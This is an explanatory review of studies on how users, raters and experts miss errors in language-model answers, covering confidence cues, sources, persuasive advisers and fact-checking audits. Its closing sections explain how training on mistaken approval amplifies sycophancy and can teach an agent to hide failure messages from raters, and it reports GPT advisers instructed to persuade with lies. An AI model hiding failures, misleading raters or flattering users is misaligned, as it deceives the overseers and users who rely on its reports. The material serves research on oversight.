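Here the judgements are grouped by stated confidence. For group m, conf_m is the average confidence, acc_m is the share of answers that were right, and n_m / N is the group's share of all judgements. If people's average confidence in a group of answers is 90% and 60% of those answers are right, the group's error is 30 points. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 29 points. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did no better than the rest.

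Estimates can also fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. So most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong didn't reach the reader.

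Steyvers and colleagues call these differences between people and models the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap is more convincing. To cover the full range of model confidence, the team chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a chatbot to be right more often would therefore look overconfident, but that expectation wouldn't explain why they had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

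In a second set of experiments, each explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Different people saw different wording for the same question, and the wording did not depend on whether the answer was right.

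People's confidence rose at each step as the wording went from "not sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, which isn't a meaningful difference. Steyvers and colleagues think people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue.

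Here too, the explanations differed in more than wording. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer, velocity. But when the prompt told it to express doubt, it gave a reason, saying that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who lost confidence after that was responding to that argument as well as the doubtful tone.

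The team then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high-probability ones. Both gaps were narrower in these cases than with normal explanations. This suggests that people can reasonably treat confidence as evidence, but models often sound equally confident whether or not they are likely to be right.

However, judging the model's accuracy better didn't help people answer better. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they gave the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

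More text doesn't always make errors harder to catch. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals 15 answers from GPT-5 to problems from a critical-thinking test. Seven had a wrong conclusion. The researchers sorted the answers by length afterwards and estimated how likely people were to reject the wrong ones:

| Length of wrong answer | Chance of rejecting it | 95% interval |
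|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

The intervals overlap, and with seven wrong answers across three lengths, each estimate rests on only a few problems. One or two obvious mistakes among the medium answers could have produced the whole pattern. The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, and some participants noticed that the two didn't match. A wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph gives no such clue. The study is weak evidence that medium-length answers are best, but it is a reason not to assume that each extra sentence makes people more trusting.

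### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and links help people reject wrong answers. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The eight responses covered each combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, once.

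| What Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding only sources lowered it by 10 points, and adding only an explanation raised it by about 5. Adding both left it almost unchanged.

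These rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Random guessing would have got half of them right, so people must have been leaning towards the wrong answer. This also explains why participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when it was wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates. Theta was also wrong half the time, which makes it much less reliable than current models are on most questions, although participants didn't know how often it was wrong.

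People rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for how well the response justified its answer was 5.51 when Theta was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. Without an explanation or sources, both averages were below 3.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, and people were right 19.5% of the time when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

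An earlier part of the study suggests that people check more when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud on a video call while they answered questions with ChatGPT. These participants checked sources 64% of the time when sources were available, compared with 26% in the online experiment. But when ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases.

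Spending more time checking a claim doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with the help of model explanations or retrieved passages. The correlation between time and accuracy was only about 0.1. When people with this help misjudged a claim, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

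Some errors took almost no effort to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Some people noticed, but most still agreed with an answer they could have rejected by comparing two numbers on the screen. However, the contradictions occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

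Kim and colleagues used real sources that were mostly accurate, so a person who opened one had a good chance of finding that Theta was wrong. They didn't test links that fail to support the answer, the kind that Search Arena voters seemed to reward. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised the average justification rating from 2.81 to 3.90, even though most people didn't open them. The presence of links probably made wrong answers look better supported, but in this experiment links also gave people a way to find the error, and overall they did more good than harm. Irrelevant links would probably still make wrong answers look better supported, but they wouldn't help people find the error.

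### Choosing answers despite knowing they are false

In the experiments described so far, people had to work out whether an answer was true. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) instead told participants whether an answer was true. They ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 300 people, each of whom saw five pairs of ChatGPT responses and chose one response from each pair.

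In two of the experiments, both responses in each pair had the same text, but one was marked to show accuracy. True statements were bold and underlined, false ones were grey and crossed out, and opinions were left plain. In the other two, the pairs were about recent events that ChatGPT had no information on. One response stated this, and the other was a confident false answer. Participants knew in advance that one of the two was false.

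In one experiment of each type, participants only chose the response they preferred. In the other, after each choice, they also had to say whether a particular sentence in the chosen response was true. Anyone who answered wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

| Preference | Choice only | Choice, then a question about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text over marked text | 223 of 370 (60%) | 192 of 375 (51%) |
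| Confident falsehood over admitted ignorance | 247 of 355 (70%) | 273 of 400 (68%) |

The paper's abstract gives the two main results as 61% and 69%, slightly different from these counts.

The question about truth came after the choice, so it couldn't have affected people's choice in the first pair. By the second pair, they knew that another question was coming and that they would lose time if they got it wrong, and the preference for unmarked text disappeared. This fits the idea that people weigh effort, because the markings save work only for someone who needs to know what is true. People who didn't need to know may just have disliked the look of text full of underlining and crossed-out words. In their comments, participants called the unmarked version neater and the marked one more convenient for checking facts.

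Participants may not have paid much attention to the markings. Those who chose marked text could still see it when they answered the question about truth, and the markings showed the answer. Yet only 74% answered correctly, hardly more than the 70% among those who chose unmarked text. So some participants may not have known which statements were false.

The preference for confident falsehoods barely changed when people had to answer a question afterwards. This seems to be strong evidence that people dislike "I don't know", although the same participants said they wanted accuracy. They gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food.

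Another explanation is that many participants may have picked whichever response looked more like a complete answer, since they hadn't asked the questions, would never use the answers, and earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work. The statistical tests also treated the five choices from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The finding is still relevant to rating, since raters don't ask the questions or use the answers either. If people choose a full answer they know is false over an admission of ignorance, they are unlikely to be stricter when nobody has told them it is false. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that refusals lowered scores more than any other error, although refusing a request isn't the same as admitting ignorance. Mild doubt seems to bother people less. Tentative wording made little difference to an answer's chance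 of winning in the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, so people may dislike the lack of an answer more than the uncertainty.

### Which explanations the results favour

The best-supported explanation is that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. It holds for three models and two types of question in Steyvers and colleagues' work, and for a quite different task in Hosking and colleagues'. Neither team kept the claims identical while changing the tone, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but changes in content probably don't explain all of it. The effect of length probably has a similar cause, since a long explanation may well look like the work of someone who knows the subject. Ease of reading doesn't obviously account for the effect, because a long explanation takes more reading than a short one.

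The effort of checking explains only part of why people accept wrong answers. People rejected more wrong answers when they had links to accurate pages, and they cared more about markings when mistakes lost them time. But many people accepted self-contradictory explanations, and most of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, though some may not have found the relevant passage. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, so their results don't show whether people would check more if they earned more for correct judgements.

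People in the experiments chose against "I don't know" when nothing depended on their choice. This result may not apply to someone with a real question, such as a patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together.

The experiments provide the least evidence about processing fluency, even though it is the explanation most closely tied to the smooth prose of language models. Hosking and colleagues came closest to testing it when they compared simple and complex language. They found no clear effect, but the test was crude because it also changed the content. An effect as small as the one from coloured letters (0.13 standard deviations) would also be easy to miss, since a study comparing two groups would need more than 900 independent judgements in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. A better test would present the same false claims in smooth and clumsy prose, with the same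 length and level of confidence, and count how often people accept them.

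## Tests with known answers: how often users and raters miss errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors people miss is to establish which answers are wrong before anyone judges them, then count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Researchers rarely use errors that models make on their own, because someone would have to find each one. They usually tell a model to argue for a false answer, or change a detail in a true statement. This makes the count exact, but these errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own.

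The studies by Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. also used questions with known answers, but participants read one short response per question and couldn't reply to it. People who use a chatbot every week can ask it follow-up questions and might learn from experience how far to trust it.

### Learning whether to trust an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people do learn this. Their 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each had two possible answers, and people got only about half of them right. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down.)

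Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

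The third of the four experiments gives the clearest count of missed errors. For the fifth conversation with each of 420 students, Jones and colleagues picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser, GPT-4.5, always argued for the wrong answer. The students' average confidence in their right answers was 95%. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and others got no feedback. Some saw only a one-line hint from the adviser instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many gave up their right answer for the adviser's wrong one.

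| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. With about 50 students in each group, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

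Students who learned from feedback that the adviser had been wrong four times mostly ignored it, but those who learned that it had been right four times gave up a right answer 67% of the time. Deferring to it was reasonable, because they had been confidently wrong about two of those four questions and the adviser had been right. Feedback can therefore protect people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but leave them more exposed to the occasional errors of one that is usually right. Current chatbots are right about most of what people ask, so the 67% figure is probably the more relevant one, although few users get feedback this prompt or this clear.

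In the first two experiments, students were unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser answered it correctly about half the time. Without feedback, advisers that had always, sometimes or never been right persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students. With feedback, the figures were 95%, 80% and 61%. So most students still followed an adviser after learning that it had been wrong all four times. In a survey afterwards, this group rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

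Students without feedback resisted some of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting wrong answers didn't make them trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

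AI advisers were only slightly more persuasive when they were right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. When people disagreed with an adviser, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% if it was arguing for the wrong one. This gap grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in their original answer to 17 points for someone 90% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is where being right helped the adviser least. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers.

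### Human advisers

The fourth experiment, which involved 386 adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a person. GPT-5 was already ahead in the first conversation, before it had a track record. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

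But the human advisers were other participants, not experts, and they argued for whichever side the researchers gave them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with under 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The result shows that GPT-5 makes a better case than an ordinary adult with no preparation, but it doesn't show whether people would trust GPT-5 over a physics teacher.

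Human advisers also did much worse when they had to defend something false. On the fifth question, they succeeded 65% of the time with the right answer and 33% with the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that falls just short of statistical significance. The two gaps do not differ significantly from each other, so defending a false claim may lower a language model's success rate less than a human's, but these results don't establish that.

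### Why these were not ordinary errors

The AI advisers in these experiments were instructed to persuade the participant, allowed to lie and forbidden to change sides. When they argued for a wrong answer, 94% of their conversations contained false statements. Participants therefore faced a whole case built to mislead them, which isn't usually true when a chatbot gets the year of a Nobel Prize wrong.

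It is hard to know which way this affects the results. A model instructed to deceive can choose misleading arguments, which should make it more persuasive, but it also has to defend a position that may be inconsistent. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. Models instructed to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations.

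GPT-5 also made some ordinary mistakes while arguing for the right answer. Nearly half of them came from a question that asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth, scaled down to the same size, is smoother. For example, GPT-5 said Mount Everest would be 0.15 mm high on a 57 mm ball, when it would be about 0.04 mm. A wrong detail like this in an otherwise sound answer is much closer to the errors that users of current models meet, but Jones and colleagues don't report whether anyone noticed it.

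The participants had to answer without looking anything up, and they earned nothing extra for being right. The results therefore measure how well people can judge an answer from the conversation alone.

### An early test of warnings

Developers can warn people that an assistant makes mistakes if they don't learn this from experience. By 2023, ChatGPT showed a notice about possible inaccuracies. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a similar notice on 419 untrained readers in the United States.

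For the study, GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions, one true, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. When the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtly false one was "a pale violet hue", and the obviously false one was neon green, a "closely guarded secret of space agencies". Each reader saw 18 answers, six of each type, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Half of the readers saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

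| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | False answers spotted, no warning | False answers spotted, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The one-line warning helped people spot 7 to 9 more false answers in every hundred and didn't make them doubt the true ones, but they still missed two thirds of the subtle errors. Some of those misses were probably people who weren't sure and chose the midpoint of the scale. The warning also made readers more likely to click "dislike" on false answers, but no less likely to click "like" or "share".

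The study is now mainly of historical interest. Even its subtle errors changed the main point of the answer, often with a telltale word such as "surprisingly", whereas current models are more likely to get a detail wrong. Readers also saw the warning for the first time, in a session that typically lasted 16 minutes, but someone who has seen it under every answer for a year may no longer read it.

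### Specialists checking research reports

Raters can have three advantages over the people in these experiments. They can search the web, take their time and be paid for being right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave all three advantages to raters who were also experts.

The raters were PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty. AI research agents from OpenAI and Google, and an open one, then searched the web and wrote long reports answering the questions. Each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies only about five raters.

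From each report, the team sampled about 40 sentences, favouring ones that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The specialists could label a sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A sentence counted as supported if credible sources backed every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicted it. One bad detail made the whole sentence inconclusive or contradictory. This standard is much closer to factual accuracy than to support by a single reference document.

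About a quarter of the sentences were known-answer claims. To make the false ones, Huang and colleagues first studied how research agents go wrong and then introduced the same kinds of error into real sentences from the reports:

- A sentence about antibiotic resistance genes in soil credited two papers with two findings. The altered version swapped the papers.
- A sentence gave the frequency of resistance genes as about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered version gave one in 300.
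- A sentence listed persistence among several factors associated with better listening scores in language learners. The altered version called it the primary factor and dismissed the others.

The team checked by hand that each alteration had introduced an error. For the true known-answer claims, it chose narrow statements with a citation and checked that the source supported them. When the team later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists accepted its verdict on all but one (99.3%).

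The specialists knew that the set contained hidden tests and that their full pay, averaging about $30 an hour, depended on passing them. Before getting any help from AI, they judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. They also reported high confidence in their answers.

### What 60.8% means

The test set has 143 known-answer claims, of which 120 are altered and 23 are supported. The specialists scored 60.8%, or 87 correct out of 143. If they recognised all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%) and accepted the other 47%, in reports on questions they had written themselves. The paper also gives the mix as one supported claim to four unsupported ones, in which case they would have caught 51%.

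The highest false positive rate consistent with the score is 47%. For every supported claim the specialists wrongly rejected, they must have caught one more error. If they had rejected all 23 supported claims, they would have caught 87 of the 120 errors and accepted the rest, about 28%. The true rate is therefore between 28% and 47%. It is probably nearer 47%, because a specialist is unlikely to reject many narrow claims that have a good citation.

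The 60.8% score is easy to misread because most of the hidden claims were false. A rater who rejected every one without reading it would have scored 84%. The same specialists would score much higher in ordinary work, where fewer claims are false. Among the test claims that nobody had altered, 27% were unsupported. On that mix, a rater who recognises every supported claim and catches 53% of the errors would score about 87%.

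Because there are three labels, it is unclear how Huang and colleagues calculated the 53%. When they score automatic checkers, they merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into a single label, "unsupported", but they don't say whether they did the same for the specialists. If they required an exact match, a specialist who called a planted error inconclusive when the official label was contradictory would have been marked wrong despite noticing a problem, and the share of errors caught would be higher than 53%. It seems more likely that they merged the labels, because they describe the altered claims simply as unsupported.

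### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Some errors that research agents made on their own look just like the planted ones. One report said a 2024 trial called PILLAR found that 75% of US participants preferred an injection to a daily pill for preventing HIV, but the press release it cited didn't mention the trial. Another report gave a correlation of 0.798 between engagement and positive emotions such as hope, although the study had not separated positive emotions from negative ones.

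Other natural errors are harder to plant. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to a scheduling problem, and the specialist marked this inconclusive because no review of the field had established it. A researcher who plants an error must be able to show that it is wrong, so planted errors tend to be wrong numbers and names rather than vague exaggerations. An omission, such as a failure to mention a larger study with the opposite result, is also difficult to plant by changing one sentence. This suggests that natural errors may be harder to judge on average. But some natural errors, such as invented papers, are easier to judge because a rater who searches for the paper will find nothing, while both papers in the planted swap exist.

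Huang and colleagues can't compare the two directly because they know about a natural error only if a specialist or an AI agent found it. Undetected natural errors are labeled "supported" in the dataset.

Some evidence suggests that experts misjudge natural claims too. Huang and colleagues ran their AI checker on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, an older dataset of model-written answers labelled by experts, and its verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. They set aside 14 sentences that weren't factual claims and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new experts, without showing them either verdict. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28 of the 30. One sentence originally labelled correct stated that an in-memory database keeps no data on disk, but many do. These are disputed cases, so they don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. The new experts could also use language models, which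 may have led them to the same conclusions as the checker. Still, many of these original labels were wrong or at least hard to defend.

### How audits raised accuracy to 90.9%

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review their own labels in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks each claim and gives a verdict with evidence. When the verdict differs from the current label, the specialist compares the arguments for each and changes the label only if the agent's argument is stronger. The next round starts from the revised labels and uses a better agent.

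The specialists first worked unaided, and three audits followed. The first audit used SmolAgents on GPT-4.1, the second used the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on GPT-4.1, and the third used DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good each agent was, and they were warned that both the agents and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third, which left 13 of the 143 labels wrong. If all 13 were for altered claims, the false positive rate had fallen from 47% to 11%.

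The results of the first audit show where the improvement came from. Here are the paper's percentages converted to numbers of claims:

| Specialist alone | AI agent | Specialist right after audit | Specialist wrong after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The agent alone was right on 104 claims (73%) and the specialists alone on 87 (61%), but together they got 115 right (80%). The specialists switched to the agent's answer in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent was right, and kept their own in 19 of the 23 where only they were right. They did much better than Jones and colleagues' students, perhaps because they knew the field and could check the evidence. The agent was also meant to answer correctly, and gave its sources.

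However, nobody corrected any of the 16 claims that both the specialist and the agent had got wrong. The procedure reviews a label only when an agent disagrees with it, so an error they share stays until a better agent disputes it.

The experiment had no comparison group of specialists who looked again without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from repeated review. The three audits together took 34.5% of the specialists' time on the test set, compared with 65.5% for the unaided first round, because there was less to dispute each time. In a simulation where specialists reviewed only three quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was still 89.5%.

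The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes for each of its 944 claims, which include a separate set that the team labelled itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed most of the factual errors in their experiment, probably spent less than three minutes on two whole answers. Few companies would pay for 25 minutes per claim, and even specialists working at about that pace missed many errors until an AI agent pointed them out.

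### Fact-checkers and the news

The specialists in DeepFact each worked alone, while Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had at least two experts check each claim in *NewsBench*. Their company, Forum AI, collected answers about politics and current events from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, and used AI to split them into single claims. Specialists with fact-checking experience then searched for evidence and labelled each claim true or false. When they disagreed, a more senior expert decided.

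The experts' agreement on the roughly 300 test claims was 0.39, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. About 20% of the test claims were false. Two people who each labelled 20% of claims false at random would disagree on 32% of them (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the experienced fact-checkers used the two labels in about those proportions, their alpha of 0.39 means that they disagreed on about 20% of the claims ((1 − 0.39) × 32%). An earlier set of claims, which the team used to develop its guidelines, gave an alpha of 0.47.

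The experts agreed more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than about whether its claims were true. They judged neutrality by following a detailed flowchart, which helps explain the higher agreement. Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and found that most disagreements about truth were over how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether those governments amount to "most".

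Under NewsBench's instructions, experts were to label a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous. In DeepFact, a claim without enough evidence counts as unsupported. A plausible invention that nobody can confirm or refute would therefore pass in NewsBench but fail in DeepFact, so error rates from the two projects aren't comparable, even if the raters are equally careful.

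Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge to apply the same instructions. It was more reliable at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, and seemed to reject too many claims the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60%, the AI judge was right or the claim had a specific problem that made the verdict debatable. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained.

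So some of the AI judge's apparent mistakes were errors that the experts had missed. Wilde and colleagues don't separate the clear misses from the debatable cases, so the experts were wrong on at most 60% of the reviewed claims. In the other 40%, the experts' label stood. The review covered only claims that the AI judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. If both accepted a false claim, nobody rechecked it, as in DeepFact's audits.

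### Why agreement is not accuracy

The low alpha of 0.39 doesn't show how often the experts were wrong, and a high alpha would not have shown that they were right. Suppose four people each check the same 20 claims, five of which are false. All four correctly accept the 15 true claims. Ann and Ben rely on the same out-of-date web page, and both accept the same four false claims and reject the fifth. Cara and Dev each look for their own sources, and each accepts a different false claim and rejects the other four.

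| | Ann and Ben | Cara and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Claims they label the same way | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| False claims each person accepts | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| False positive rate | 80% | 20% |

Ann and Ben agree perfectly but miss four times as many errors as the other pair. A company that chose raters by how often they agree would therefore pick the less accurate pair.

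Real raters can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They may share a popular misconception or open the same top search result, and assertive wording can make all of them less careful. They may also copy each other. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that a second rater whose specialty differed even slightly from the report's subject often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

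Changing the instructions can raise agreement between raters whether or not it makes their ratings more accurate. When Wilde and colleagues refined their rules for classifying sources, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and the clearer definitions were probably an improvement. But a rule such as "if in doubt, mark it true" can also make raters more consistent without helping them find more errors.

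Hiring more raters helps less than one might expect, even if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each rater accepts 47% of errors, the highest rate consistent with the DeepFact specialists' unaided score. A majority vote of three such raters would accept about 46%, because each rater catches only 53% of errors. If a single objection were enough to reject a claim, about 10% of errors would get through (0.47³), but the raters would also reject more true claims. If all three tend to miss the same errors, as Ann and Ben do, neither rule helps much.

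## What happens when mistaken approval is used to train a model

Training a model on raters' approval rewards it for the errors they miss. The harm depends on how often raters approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones.

Suppose a company has two versions of a model, and raters approve or reject each answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 65% |
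| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 60% |
| All answers that raters approve | 72% | about 83% |

The last row comes from this formula:

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the model's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that raters approve, and f is the share of wrong answers they approve (the false positive rate). The approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 for model A and 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.8275 for model B. Training on approval therefore favours B, which is wrong more often. About a quarter of B's approved answers are wrong, compared with an eighth of A's.

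Almost all of B's lead comes from raters approving its wrong answers more often than A's. If they approved only 30% of B's wrong answers, as they do with A's, B's approval rate would be 72.25% and the two models would be nearly tied.

The formula also shows how small changes affect approval. For model A, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of approval (t − f), while one more point on the false positive rate adds 0.3 (1 − a). Although accuracy adds more per point, it may be much harder to learn than a convincing tone. For model B, a point of accuracy adds only 0.35 points of approval, because raters approve most of its wrong answers anyway. The incentive to mislead should therefore be strongest on questions that the model can't answer and the raters can't check.

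### How training magnifies a small preference

RLHF doesn't usually choose between two finished models but gradually changes one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this can go for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false. They start from a standard result about training that seeks reward but penalises drift from the original model. With ideal training,

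new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward.

For example, suppose a user wrongly believes that Fleming won his Nobel Prize in 1943. The model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters who compare the two replies prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time, a preference so slight that few people would notice it in the ratings. A reward model that learns this preference will score the agreeable reply 0.2 points higher. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%.

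The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised this to about 7%, so a model that starts out very likely to give the correct answer is partly protected.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers. When training is strong, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common, even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the outcome of training as little as possible.

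### Raters who see only part of the situation

Raters can also make mistakes because they don't see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads only the log. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message or let it appear in the log. When the log contains no error message, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer the log without an error, and training will teach the agent to hide errors.

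They prove that something like this has to happen whenever the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the best behaviour. Let J be the average true value of what an agent does, and J_obs the average value that raters think it has. Raters overestimate some outcomes, by an average of E⁺ across all outcomes, and underestimate others, by an average of E⁻. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Switching from the behaviour that is best to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference J_obs − J grows. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both.

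Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ "deceptive inflation", though the paper's definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. When E⁻ falls, raters underestimate the agent less, but here the fall comes with a loss of true value. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

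A rater who judges a chatbot's answer without looking anything up is much like the rater with the log. They see the year 1943 in the answer, but not the record of who won the prize that year. Here, deceptive inflation could mean inventing details and stating them confidently, and overjustification could mean giving long explanations that reassure the rater but waste the user's time. A model that picks its own references may also learn to pick the ones that convince raters.

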